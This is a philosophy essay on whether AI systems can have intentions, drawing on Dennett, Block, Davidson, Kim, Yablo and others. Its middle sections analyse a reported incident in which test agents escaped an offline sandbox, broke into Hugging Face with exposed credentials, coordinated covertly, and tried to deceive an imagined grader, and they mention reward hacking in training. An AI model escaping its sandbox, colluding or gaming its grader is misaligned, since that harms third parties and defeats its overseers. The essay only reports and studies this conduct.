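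For a machine to have intentions of this kind, it would have to act on a principle that it represents, not just put one into words. In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to judge, as a Kantian would, a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini produced a maxim for Harry and concluded that he could not will it as a universal law. Asked for other possible maxims, it suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he could not afford a better one, and its response treated that case as harder. Sanwoolu takes this as a sign that such systems can do something like human practical judgement. But Gemini was judging Harry's choice rather than making one of its own. To act on a maxim, a system would have to apply it to its own choices, so that it would choose differently if it represented a different maxim.

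## The view that intentions are patterns found by interpretation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could tell, without looking inside a system, whether it acts on a principle or goal or merely produces sentences about one. On his view, if we can reliably predict what a system does by assuming that it has certain goals and acts sensibly on its beliefs, then it has those goals, and there is no further question of whether it really has them.

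### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced this idea with a chess computer in his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". Suppose the computer's opponent has just left a rook undefended. An engineer could predict the computer's next move from the *physical stance*, by using the laws of physics to work out what the voltages in its circuits will do, but this would take her far longer than the game. A programmer could use the *design stance*. She knows that the program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best score, so she can do the same calculation and ignore the electricity. She has to assume that the machine is working as designed. If a chip has overheated, she needs the physical stance.

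The opponent takes the *intentional stance*. He assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will do what makes sense given both. From this he predicts that it will take his rook, without needing to know anything about its circuits or program.

The intentional stance also works on a thermostat. We can say it wants the room at twenty degrees, believes the room is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. Dennett accepted this, and held that thermostats and people differ in how rich and varied their beliefs and goals are, with no sharp line between them. But the stance is almost no help with a thermostat, because its design is so simple.

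### Patterns and noise

Dennett compared a belief to a centre of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but a claim about where it lies is true or false. His view is therefore not a theory of useful fictions, though it can sound like one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what makes such claims true. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

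Suppose a grid of 10,000 squares alternates between black and white, except that 100 squares scattered at random have the wrong colour. Listing every square takes 10,000 bits. Stating the rule and the position of each exception takes only a little over 1,400, because each position takes about 14 bits and the rule takes only a few. The pattern is real even though it is imperfect. In the same way, a person can have a goal and sometimes fail to act on it.

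In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and tells her husband he can bring his boss home to dinner if he picks up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people, one holding a bottle. The Martians make the same prediction by tracing an enormous number of particles, and the listener's success would look like magic to them. Dennett thought they would be missing something real, because many different sequences of movements would have brought the wine to the house. If one shop had been shut, the husband would have tried another.

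On Dennett's view, two interpreters may explain the same behaviour by different goals, each with its own exceptions, and predict it equally well. He accepted that no deeper fact would then make one of them right. Davidson would disagree about Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a cream soda and went to a barber who sold drinks. For Davidson, Larry's reason for going was the wish that caused the trip. Interpreters can usually, but not always, separate the two wishes by considering more cases, such as what Larry would do if the barber stopped selling drinks. The philosopher of science James McAllister raises a similar problem about scientific data, which contain many patterns, and it is hard to say which are evidence of something in the world.

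### Why the view needs no particular inner cause

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reports hearing the designer of one chess program complain about a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting how the rival would play, but nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together.

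A causal theorist would look for a state that represents what the program is to do and directs its moves. Dennett agreed that something inside a system must produce its behaviour, but he denied that the system must contain a separate part for each belief or intention we ascribe to it. If a programmer changed one line of code and the program stopped bringing its queen out early, she would have found a cause of that tendency, but the designer's complaint would still be true if she found no such line.

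### A table with every answer in it

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour. Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible way such a conversation could go. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line. It could make a promise in the first minute and keep it in the fiftieth. Block thought the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and saying that it intended to keep its promise seems just as wrong as calling it intelligent.

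The quickest reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine, but he was asking what intelligence *is*, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The machine is impossible because there are too many possible conversations. If a conversation has thirty turns and a person can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each, the person's side can go in 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

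We could say instead that the intentions belong to the programmers, who worked out every answer in advance. The machine's conversation would reflect their plans, as a recording of a chess game reflects the plans of the players. This sounds right, but accepting it means conceding that behaviour alone does not show whose intentions are involved. The explanation also fails if the table came into existence by chance, since then nobody planned the answers. A determined follower of Dennett might accept that the machine has intentions, but few people will find that easier to believe than Block's verdict.

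It seems better to add a modest requirement about a system's internal workings: to have intentions, it must produce its behaviour by using the same information and abilities in many situations, rather than by storing a separate response for each. This fits Dennett's definition of a pattern, since Block's machine has to store in full what a planner could produce from much less information. The requirement is causal, so accepting it partly concedes the causal theorist's point, but a system can meet it without having an inner state for each intention.

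A language model cannot be Block's machine, because its weights take up far too little space to hold a reply to every possible conversation. But it may have memorised some passages, so carrying out a plan that appears many times in its training text is much weaker evidence of intention than adapting a plan to circumstances that nobody has written about.

### List on when a system chooses

Christian List (2024) turns Dennett's approach into a test for whether a system makes choices. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he argues that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of its beliefs, sometimes has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through its beliefs and goals. Free will in this sense does not require a power to break the laws of nature. He tests for these conditions by asking whether our best explanation of the system's behaviour has to describe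 it in these terms.

List argues that a computer running a deterministic program could still meet the condition about alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. If we specify the state of every circuit, only one next step is possible. But if we say only that a delivery robot is comparing two routes and prefers quiet streets, many circuit states fit this description, and they may lead to different routes. We explain behavior by goals at this higher level. An economist who explains why someone bought a bicycle assumes that the buyer could have bought something else, without asking whether the buyer's neurons are deterministic.

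List explains control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without it, and if with it he would still have raised his arm in other, similar circumstances. This helps with Davidson's nervous climber. His wish to be rid of the weight did not control his hands in List's sense, because with the same wish and steadier nerves he would have kept his grip.

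List denies that thermostats and chess computers choose, because we can explain both without mentioning goals. He says we can treat the chess computer as a device with a rule that takes it from each position to the next. This is less convincing than his claim about the thermostat. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible chess positions, so nobody could write out the rule case by case. A short version would have to be something like "play the move with the highest score", which mentions a goal again. List mentions this worry in a note.

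List's test has also become easier to pass. In 2024 he asked whether it was *indispensable* to view a system as a choosing agent, but in the final version (List 2025) he asks whether we have *good explanatory reasons* to do so. The change avoids a problem, because a cleverer observer, such as a Martian, might not need to view the system that way, and whether a system makes choices should not depend on how clever its observers are. But someone playing against a chess computer has good reasons to explain its moves by its goals. List would now have to explain why those reasons are not good enough, or accept that the computer makes choices.

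### Shea on goals that fit together

Suppose a household robot spends the afternoon filling a bath, emptying it, and filling it again. Saying that it wants the bath full and also wants it empty would not help us predict what it will do next. An interpreter can predict behaviour only by ascribing goals that fit together, or that the system at least ranks in a fairly stable way.

Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that views like Dennett's make coherence part of what it is to be an agent. Realists, in his sense, hold that representations of goals are real states inside a system, which researchers could identify one at a time. Two such states might not work together, since each could drive behaviour that undoes what the other achieved. Shea concludes that realists need to add coherence as a requirement.

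In a summary he published in April 2026, Shea gives the example of eating at a buffet. He wants food, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he holds back. If he weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, he would achieve neither. He thinks a system becomes more of an agent as its ways of reconciling its goals become more sophisticated. A system that can pursue many complicated goals also has more need to reconcile them, because they can interfere with each other in more ways.

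Shea allows that people are often incoherent, so he can only be asking for some coherence. Jeremy, a student in Korsgaard's example, drifts from his desk to a bookshop to a bar, but he still enters the bookshop intentionally, because one short action requires little coherence. A project that lasts for days requires much more, which is also why Bratman thought a person's plans have to be consistent with one another.

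### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The episode started a public argument about whether to describe such agents as having goals.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It gave the agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, turned off some of its usual safeguards, and ran them in an environment meant to have no internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got on to the internet, used login credentials that others had left exposed, and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They also exchanged messages through shared software. OpenAI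 disclosed the incident on 21 July and described the agents' actions as unintended.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to examine the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then wrote an account for general readers that described a series of AI "civilizations". Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that Anil Seth, a leading researcher on consciousness, called it "dangerously misleading". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that words such as "wanting" can carry the unstated assumption that a system is sentient, and that they distract from OpenAI's own failures. The intentional stance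 doesn't support the conclusion that a system is sentient, though some readers may well draw it from these words, because the chess player who says that the computer wants his rook is not saying that it feels anything.

### What an explanation by goals predicts

If we take the intentional stance, the agents had a false belief about how OpenAI would grade them. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that ExploitGym required as proof of success. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not found the code in the intended way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and the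 attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search.

Someone who knew only how the grading worked would have expected the agents to submit their codes and stop. To predict that they would carry on, an observer needed to know what they had concluded about the scorer. The intentional stance is good at this kind of prediction. The agents' behaviour depended on their mistake about the scorer, just as people's actions depend on how they take things to be.

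Interpreters can also get an agent's beliefs wrong. In late July, an early report on the incident by Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts did not support this. Wijk and colleagues found agents repeatedly writing that what they were doing was not part of the task, and found none that concluded it was. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

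The two investigations also give different accounts of what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI system sorted the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. The researchers did not check these classifications closely. Wijk and colleagues' interpretation does explain why agents kept going after deciding that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agent that coordinated much of the work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the systems it hoped to tamper with.

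### What an explanation by training predicts

OpenAI's report explains the same behaviour from the design stance. For a language model, this stance has to cover what training rewarded as well as what engineers planned, since nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line. The company found that the models had sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident, as did tampering with the surrounding systems when the proper tools did not work.

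An observer could predict from this history where the trouble would start. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

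The goal explanation predicts some of this too, because an agent set on passing an impossible test will look for another way to pass it. But it does not explain why the agents were set on passing when they could have reported that the task was broken. Training explains that much better, although knowing what it rewarded would not have told anyone that the agents would spend days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. The agents' goals explain why they took those steps.

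The strangest behaviour is harder to explain in either way, and both explanations came only after the event. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could only help others. An interpreter who had ascribed to them only the goal of passing would have been wrong, and would have to add the goal of helping other agents. OpenAI says that it had trained the models to work together through an official tool, and that they probably extended this habit to the message board.

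In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) agrees that both kinds of explanation fit the facts, but argues that treating the agents as broadly like people works better. Anyone who did so could have expected the cooperation, the self-sacrifice and the hierarchy of planners and workers, he says, while those who treat the agents as mere programs need a new theory for each. This gives the comparison with people too much credit. Goedecke counts both cooperation and refusal as evidence for it, so it is not clear what would have counted against it. The comparison also leads to at least one poor prediction. We would expect a few of 700 people who knew that they were taking part in a break-in to tell someone, but Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Dennett's stance avoids this problem because it assumes that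 a system is rational without assuming that it is human.

### The charge of radical intentionalism

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, uses Dennett's terms to criticise the AI industry. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he criticises people who treat the answer as the only explanation worth having and so stop asking what the designers were trying to get the model to do. He thinks this suits the companies because it makes the machine accountable instead of the people who built it. He also criticises a strict design stance, arguing that a system that runs code has acted in the world whether or not it has intentions.

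Salvaggio is right that the two stances belong together. But his claim that the industry rejects the design stance outright does not fit OpenAI's report, which traces the agents' behaviour to the company's own training and faulty tasks. Describing the agents' goals does not excuse OpenAI, just as saying that a tiger was hunting does not excuse the zookeeper who left its cage open.

A strict design stance can also lead to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against, because a system may do more than its training rewarded. Training rewarded scoring well, but some agents gave up their chance of a high score, while others judged the sacrifice too great. The agent that first suggested one of these risky experiments prepared to run it, estimated the danger to its own result, and backed out.

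Salvaggio and Dennett disagree about what the success of the intentional stance means. Salvaggio thinks the stance helps only if we resist taking a model's output as evidence of genuine belief. Dennett would ask what a genuine belief is supposed to add once ascribing one reliably predicts what the system does in situations nobody prepared it for. A causal theorist can answer that it adds an inner state that produces the behaviour, which researchers would have to look for inside the model. The incident does not settle this, because the evidence consists only of what the agents did and wrote.

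### How far the evidence goes

The transcripts are imperfect evidence even of a pattern. An agent's written reasoning helps produce its next action, but it may omit or misdescribe other influences. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through them. They warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which would make the agents seem more purposeful than they were. They also could not question the research model that did most of the damage.

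A cleaner test would change one belief at a time. OpenAI could give new agents the same tasks and truthfully tell half of them that nobody would read their transcripts. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the agents' goals, the agents told this should submit their codes and leave other companies alone. If they attacked anyway, the interpretation would be wrong or at least incomplete. After the incident, OpenAI ran a different comparison and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than a hundred when the agents ran with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. Both explanations are consistent with this result, since the change might have given the agents different goals or put them back in conditions closer to their training.

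On the interpretive view, a system has an intention only if ascribing it lets us predict the system's behaviour better than any equally simple account that leaves it out. The predictions must hold in new situations, and even when the system is mistaken about its situation. The system's goals must also fit together well enough for us to tell what it will do when they conflict. If Block's table is a good counterexample, the system must also produce this behaviour from something much more compact than a list of responses. A thermostat hardly meets this standard. The agents that set out to deceive an imaginary scorer met much of it, at least for the few days they were running.

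## Does a complete mechanical description leave room for intention?

The agents that tried to deceive an imaginary scorer were also, at every step, doing arithmetic. A network multiplied numbers together, and a program drew a token from the resulting probabilities. Many people think this settles the matter, whatever patterns an interpreter finds in the behaviour. Their argument goes like this:

1. Everything a language model does follows from its weights, its input and random sampling.
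2. If we can fully account for what a system does without mentioning intentions, the system has no intentions.
3. Therefore, language models have no intentions.

The first premise is close enough to the truth. Anyone with the weights, the text and the random numbers the program drew could repeat the calculation and get the same output.

The second premise is less obvious than it looks. A blue clock is still blue even though we can explain how it keeps time without mentioning its colour. But intentions, unlike colours, are supposed to affect what their owners do. If nothing a system did ever depended on an intention, it is hard to see what it would mean to say the system had one.

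### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, relies on reasoning of this kind to argue that language models cannot be morally responsible. He thinks an agent is responsible for what it does only if it can commit itself to a course of action, which requires two things. First, the agent's states must have *intrinsic* intentionality, meaning they are about something for the agent itself and not only for the people who interpret it. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to us. Second, the agent must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet denies that language models meet either condition, and says their operation is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings" learned from data.

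Keshet is right that a model does not make a choice merely by giving different answers to the same prompt, since a random draw does not make an output anybody's decision. But random sampling doesn't rule out choice. If an agent has settled on a particular train, the draw may determine whether it writes "I'll book it" or "Let me book it" without affecting which ticket it buys. Developers can also remove the randomness by making the program always pick the most probable token, and it would be odd if this gave a model the power to choose or took it away.

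Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that a model could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good reply to someone who judges minds by behaviour alone, as Block's machine with its stored conversations shows, but functionalists care about the causal roles of the states *between* input and output. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship. Functionalists deny this, and he does not say what a state with the right role would still lack. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both, though it allows that functionalists who require a humanlike internal organisation might disagree.

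*Compatibilists* hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as a mechanism that responds to reasons produced it. Keshet accepts this, but says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". That claim comes close to the redescription fallacy of treating what a model was trained on as all that it does. Whether a trained system responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons were different, and we can test that.

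Keshet does offer one piece of evidence. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and he thinks it has no capacity to resolve the contradiction. This empirical claim has become less convincing as models have improved. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that early models were too incoherent for descriptions of their beliefs to be much use, but that highly capable ones are coherent enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. Such coherence is not yet commitment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing connects one answer with the next.

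Keshet also leaves open whether intrinsic intentionality might be physical. If it could be, a full description of a model's machinery cannot show that the model lacks it. His argument must then depend on his other claim, that a model's states derive whatever meaning they have from people. That claim concerns whose meanings and purposes the model serves.

### The man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm applied the argument from mechanism to people in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagined a finished science of the nervous system, with laws that predict a body's movements from the state of its nerves. Desires and intentions do not appear in these laws. If the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it, the finished science explains every movement of his arms and legs. Malcolm concluded that the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly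 the same way even if he had not intended to fetch his hat, so the intention had nothing to do with it.

Malcolm argued that if the science is complete, nobody has any intentions at all, not even ones that never affect what they do. And since asserting something is an intentional act, nobody can assert that the science is complete. This differs from saying "I am unconscious", because other people can truly say that I am unconscious, whereas on his view *nobody* could state that the science was complete without refuting themselves. He admitted that this does not show that such a science is impossible.

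A follower of Anscombe might deny that intentions are causes, but Malcolm did not think this would save intentional action from a complete mechanical description. He agreed that some intentions are not causes. A driver who suddenly brakes on purpose had no intention to brake beforehand, and Malcolm thought that her intention helps make the braking an action but does not produce it. Other actions, however, involve doing one thing in order to do another. A man painting a wall dips his brush in order to paint, and holds the brush in order to dip it. If nobody ever did one thing in order to do another, nobody could intentionally paint a wall.

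If a complete mechanical account that leaves out intentions shows that a language model has none, a complete mechanical account of the brain would show the same about us. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that sceptics about machine minds must either accept that their reasoning also debunks human minds or explain why a mechanical account competes with a mental one in a model but not in a person.

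She may point out that neuroscience is unfinished, whereas engineers can already write down every operation that a model performs. But people would surely still have intentions if neuroscientists finished their work. A better answer is that we already know people have intentions, so a complete account of the brain would have to be compatible with them, whereas we have no such knowledge about machines. That may be true, but in giving this answer she concedes that a system can have intentions even if a complete account of it doesn't mention them. She now needs evidence other than the arithmetic that language models lack them.

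Grzankowski and colleagues add that "it's just matrix multiplication" is a poor explanation because it fits any output, so it can't be used to predict a particular one. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but someone who carried out the actual calculation would be able to predict every token.

They also allow that a mechanical explanation sometimes makes a mental one unnecessary. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions without assuming that it has experiences. Similarly, if a chatbot writes "I'm planning to see my sister this weekend", we can explain the sentence well enough by the many people who have written such things. This undermines one piece of evidence for intentions, but it doesn't rule out other evidence.

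### Kim's exclusion argument

A sceptic could accept Malcolm's conclusion and say that intentions never cause anything, in people or machines. Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, showed how hard this result is to avoid, though he did not welcome it. If mental states have no effects, he wrote, we lose knowledge as well as agency, because perceiving, remembering and reasoning all involve mental states that cause or are caused by something.

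The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as four principles that each seem true but apparently cannot all be true together:

- *Mental causation*: some events have mental causes.
- *Physical completeness*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- *Irreducibility*: the mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
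- *Exclusion*: if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the event is overdetermined.

An event is overdetermined when two separate processes would each have been enough to produce it, such as a house fire that starts when lightning strikes just as a lit match falls into the rubbish. The success of physics and neuroscience supports completeness. The usual argument for irreducibility is that a shark and a human can both be hungry for fish despite having very different brains, so hunger cannot be one particular kind of brain activity.

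When Ruth raises her hand to vote, completeness implies that some process in her brain is enough to make her hand go up. Irreducibility implies that her intention to vote is distinct from that brain process. Exclusion then implies that the intention doesn't cause the movement. We could say that the movement is overdetermined, like a fire started by both a match and lightning. But the match and the lightning are independent, while Ruth's intention depends on her brain. It would also be strange if every intentional action had two sufficient causes.

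One solution is to give up irreducibility. If Ruth's intention *is* the state of her brain, there is only one cause, and no second cause for it to exclude. Malcolm dismissed this idea because he thought it meaningless to look for the location of an intention in someone's brain. That is a weak objection, since people once had no idea how to look for the location of a memory either. The shark example is a more serious obstacle, because anyone who identifies intentions with physical states has to say what a human being's intention has in common with the same intention in a creature or machine that is built differently inside.

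Sceptics who use the exclusion argument to deny that an AI's goals cause its output risk ruling out the arithmetic as a cause too. Weights are numbers, and many different arrangements of charge in different chips can store the same number. "The weights and the input caused the output" is therefore already a high-level explanation, which leaves out the voltages. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, neither the weights nor the matrix multiplication caused the output. The encyclopedia raises the same worry about biology, geology and economics. A sceptic who wants to explain the output by the arithmetic alone has to explain why exclusion applies to goals but not to weights.

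### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson had already proposed a way for mental causes to fit into a physical world in *Mental Events* (1970). He began with three principles. The first is that some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. The second is that every cause and its effect fall under a strict law, one without exceptions. The third is that no strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events. These principles seem to conflict, because a decision that causes a movement must fall under a strict law, but the third principle rules out strict laws about decisions.

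Davidson's solution is to reuse the distinction between events and their descriptions from his defence of reasons as causes, and to add that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. Ruth's decision to vote is also an event in her brain. It falls under a strict law of physics when described as a brain event, but not when described as a decision. He called this view *anomalous monism*. It is "monism" because every mental event is a physical event, and "anomalous" because no strict laws govern mental events under their mental descriptions.

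Davidson denied that there are strict laws linking mind and brain because of the way we ascribe beliefs. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" The definition works only if the person understands English, means to answer, and has taken the noise for a question. Each of these conditions mentions another mental state. We also have to ascribe beliefs and intentions that fit together as a more or less rational person's would, and physics has no such requirement. Davidson did not claim to have proved his conclusion, and he thought rough generalisations linking mind and brain could still be useful.

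If Davidson is right, someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to explain a single decision *as* a decision. The argument from mechanism depends on the premise that a complete account of what a system does can leave out intentions, but on his view such an account is complete only as a physical description of events. A full record of the Hugging Face agents' activations would include every event in the network. Even if one of those events was an attempt to fool the scorer, the record would not identify it as one.

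The main objection is that, on this view, an event's mental properties make no difference to what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. Its shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour makes no difference. According to *Anomalous Monism*, an encyclopedia entry on Davidson's view, a mental event can cause something only because it has a physical property that appears in a strict law. The fact that an event is a decision to vote would then have no more influence on its effects than the paperweight's colour has on the dent.

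Davidson could answer that events, not their properties, are causes, so it is a mistake to ask which property was responsible for an effect. But we can ask this about the paperweight and learn something from the answer. Anomalous monism shows that Ruth's decision caused her hand to rise, but not that her hand rose because the event was a decision to vote.

### Sophie and the slow train

*Interventionists* about causation, of whom James Woodward is the best known, answer this question with the test that showed Mary's belief about asparagus to be a cause of her eating it. One thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving other routes of influence alone, would change the second. We can check whether the colour of the paperweight matters by painting it and dropping it again.

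This also shows the weak step in Malcolm's argument. He imagined removing the man's intention to fetch his hat while leaving every nerve cell as it was, and said that the man would still have climbed the ladder. But if the man's intentions depend on his brain, he could have lacked this one only if his brain had been different, and with that difference he would have stayed on the ground. Kim's *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993) recalls that Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm immediately, arguing that both kinds of explanation can be true of the same behaviour. Malcolm himself had ended his paper by confessing that he was "not entirely convinced" that they could not both be true.

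Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that the mental cause may be the better one to cite. His example, as *Proportionality* (2021) presents it, is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. She would still have pecked if the target had been crimson, but not if it had been a colour other than red. "Scarlet" is therefore too specific, and Yablo says that redness is more *proportional* to the effect. He also held that the scarlet did not cause the peck, but we need only the weaker claim that the target's being scarlet does not prevent its redness from being a cause.

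The higher-level cause is not always the proportional one. If the trainer had rewarded Sophie only for scarlet, the pigeon would respond only to that shade, and scarlet would be the proportional cause.

Now suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest way to get to Turin, and it books a slow train at dawn. Inside the model, fifty patterns of activation, A₁ to A₅₀, all represent the goal of finding the lowest fare. Which one occurs depends on how the person phrased the request, what language it was in, and what came before it. This time it was A₁₇. Given the weights and the list of trains, A₁₇ was enough to produce the booking. But consider what would have happened otherwise:

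- If one of the other forty-nine patterns had occurred instead of A₁₇, the agent would still have booked the slow train.
- If the model had represented the goal of arriving as early as possible, the agent would have booked the express.

A₁₇ is one specific way of having the goal, just as scarlet is one specific way of being red. The goal is the proportional cause of the agent's choosing the slow train. A₁₇ may be the proportional cause of something else, such as the agent's writing "Done!" rather than "I've booked your ticket". When the agent's outputs are sampled, the goal still makes a difference, though changing it may change only the probability of each booking.

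This example assumes that the fifty patterns belong together because of what they do. If researchers had only given them the same label, and swapping A₁₇ for A₁₈ made the agent book a flight, no single goal would be causing the agent's behavior. Whether real models contain patterns that belong together in this way is an empirical question.

Yablo also claimed that a mental state stands to its underlying brain state as red stands to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues against this, partly because different shades of red exclude one another, whereas the physical states that underlie a mental state need not. This may well be right about Yablo's theory, but the train example needs only a group of patterns that lead to the same choice. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related account of how higher-level causes work. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) criticises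 their account for relying on an unexplained extra element, then defends a different version of Yablo's idea.

A harder objection is that we could do without the goal, because we could in principle predict every booking from a list of what the agent would do under every possible pattern of activation. The goal may then be a better cause only in the sense that it is more convenient for us. Even so, it is still a cause, which is enough to defeat the argument from mechanism. Similarly, listing every shade that makes Sophie peck would not show that redness makes no difference to her pecking.

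Kim would object that causation is one event *generating* another, which is more than the second event depending on the first. If he is right, we can accept everything about Sophie and the train and still ask what does the generating. He would say it is always something physical. There is no agreed way to decide between these ideas of causation. But Kim's idea doesn't support the view that only machines lack intentions, since physical events generate Ruth's movements as much as the agent's outputs.

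### Further conditions

Defeating the argument from mechanism removes an obstacle to thinking that machines have intentions, but gives us no reason to think that they do. A complete physical description of a river doesn't rule out that the river intends to reach the sea, but nobody thinks it does. Proportional causes are also common, and they need not be intentions. The proportional cause of Sophie's peck, for example, is the redness of the target.

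An Anscombean can therefore accept that the goal of finding the cheapest fare made the agent book the slow train, and still ask whether the agent booked it intentionally. For her, this depends on whether it compared the fares *in order to* find the cheapest, and whether its grasp of how the steps served the goal guided its actions or only let it describe them afterwards. A Kantian has even less reason to be troubled by a complete mechanical account, since Kant thought the same action could be both naturally caused and free, seen from two standpoints. She doubts whether the agent has a standpoint of its own, from which it could treat the low fare as a reason and might have rejected it.

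Keshet's requirement that an agent take its actions as its own belongs with these conditions, and it is the part of his paper most worth keeping. We can't tell whether a model meets that requirement from the fact that it multiplies matrices. It would be more useful to know what the model does when it finds that it has booked the wrong train.

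## Defining a machine's intent in causal terms

Computer scientists have proposed a causal definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to act as it does once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, someone looking up trains to get to a city would stop on learning that a friend will drive them there. This definition is the most exact attempt so far at the causal account of intention that Davidson despaired of completing.

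### Intentions that programmers wrote down

Earlier researchers needed such a test less because they wrote intentions into their programs. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in formal logic as "choice with commitment". Following Bratman, they described what an intention does for an agent, and they accepted that an agent can expect a side effect without intending it.

Engineers also built *belief-desire-intention* systems on Bratman's planning theory. Such a program keeps separate records of what it treats as true, its goals, and what it has committed to. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that we can look at the third record to find out what the program intends. The entries are a little like intentions because the program keeps to them and plans around them, not because of the record's label.

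A trained neural network has no such record. The older frameworks don't help us find its intentions, because they mostly take the notion of intention for granted.

### Would the agent still bother?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and leave aside intentions for the future. In its simplest form, their definition is:

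An agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if some other action would be at least as good for the agent as *a*, provided that the other action were also certain to bring about *o*.

Suppose a robot gains 10 if a parcel reaches its address and pays 3 to drive there. The engine makes a noise, which the robot neither likes nor dislikes. We can work out what the robot intends by making one outcome certain at a time:

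| What we make certain | Value of staying | Value of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| Delivery | 10 | 7 |
| Engine noise | 0 | 7 |

The robot intends the delivery because it would do better to stay where it is if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. It foresees the noise without intending it, since driving would still be the better choice even if the noise were going to happen anyway. The same test distinguishes the two gardeners at Anscombe's pump. If the people in the house were certain to die whatever he did, the murderous gardener could stop pumping, while the other would continue for his wages.

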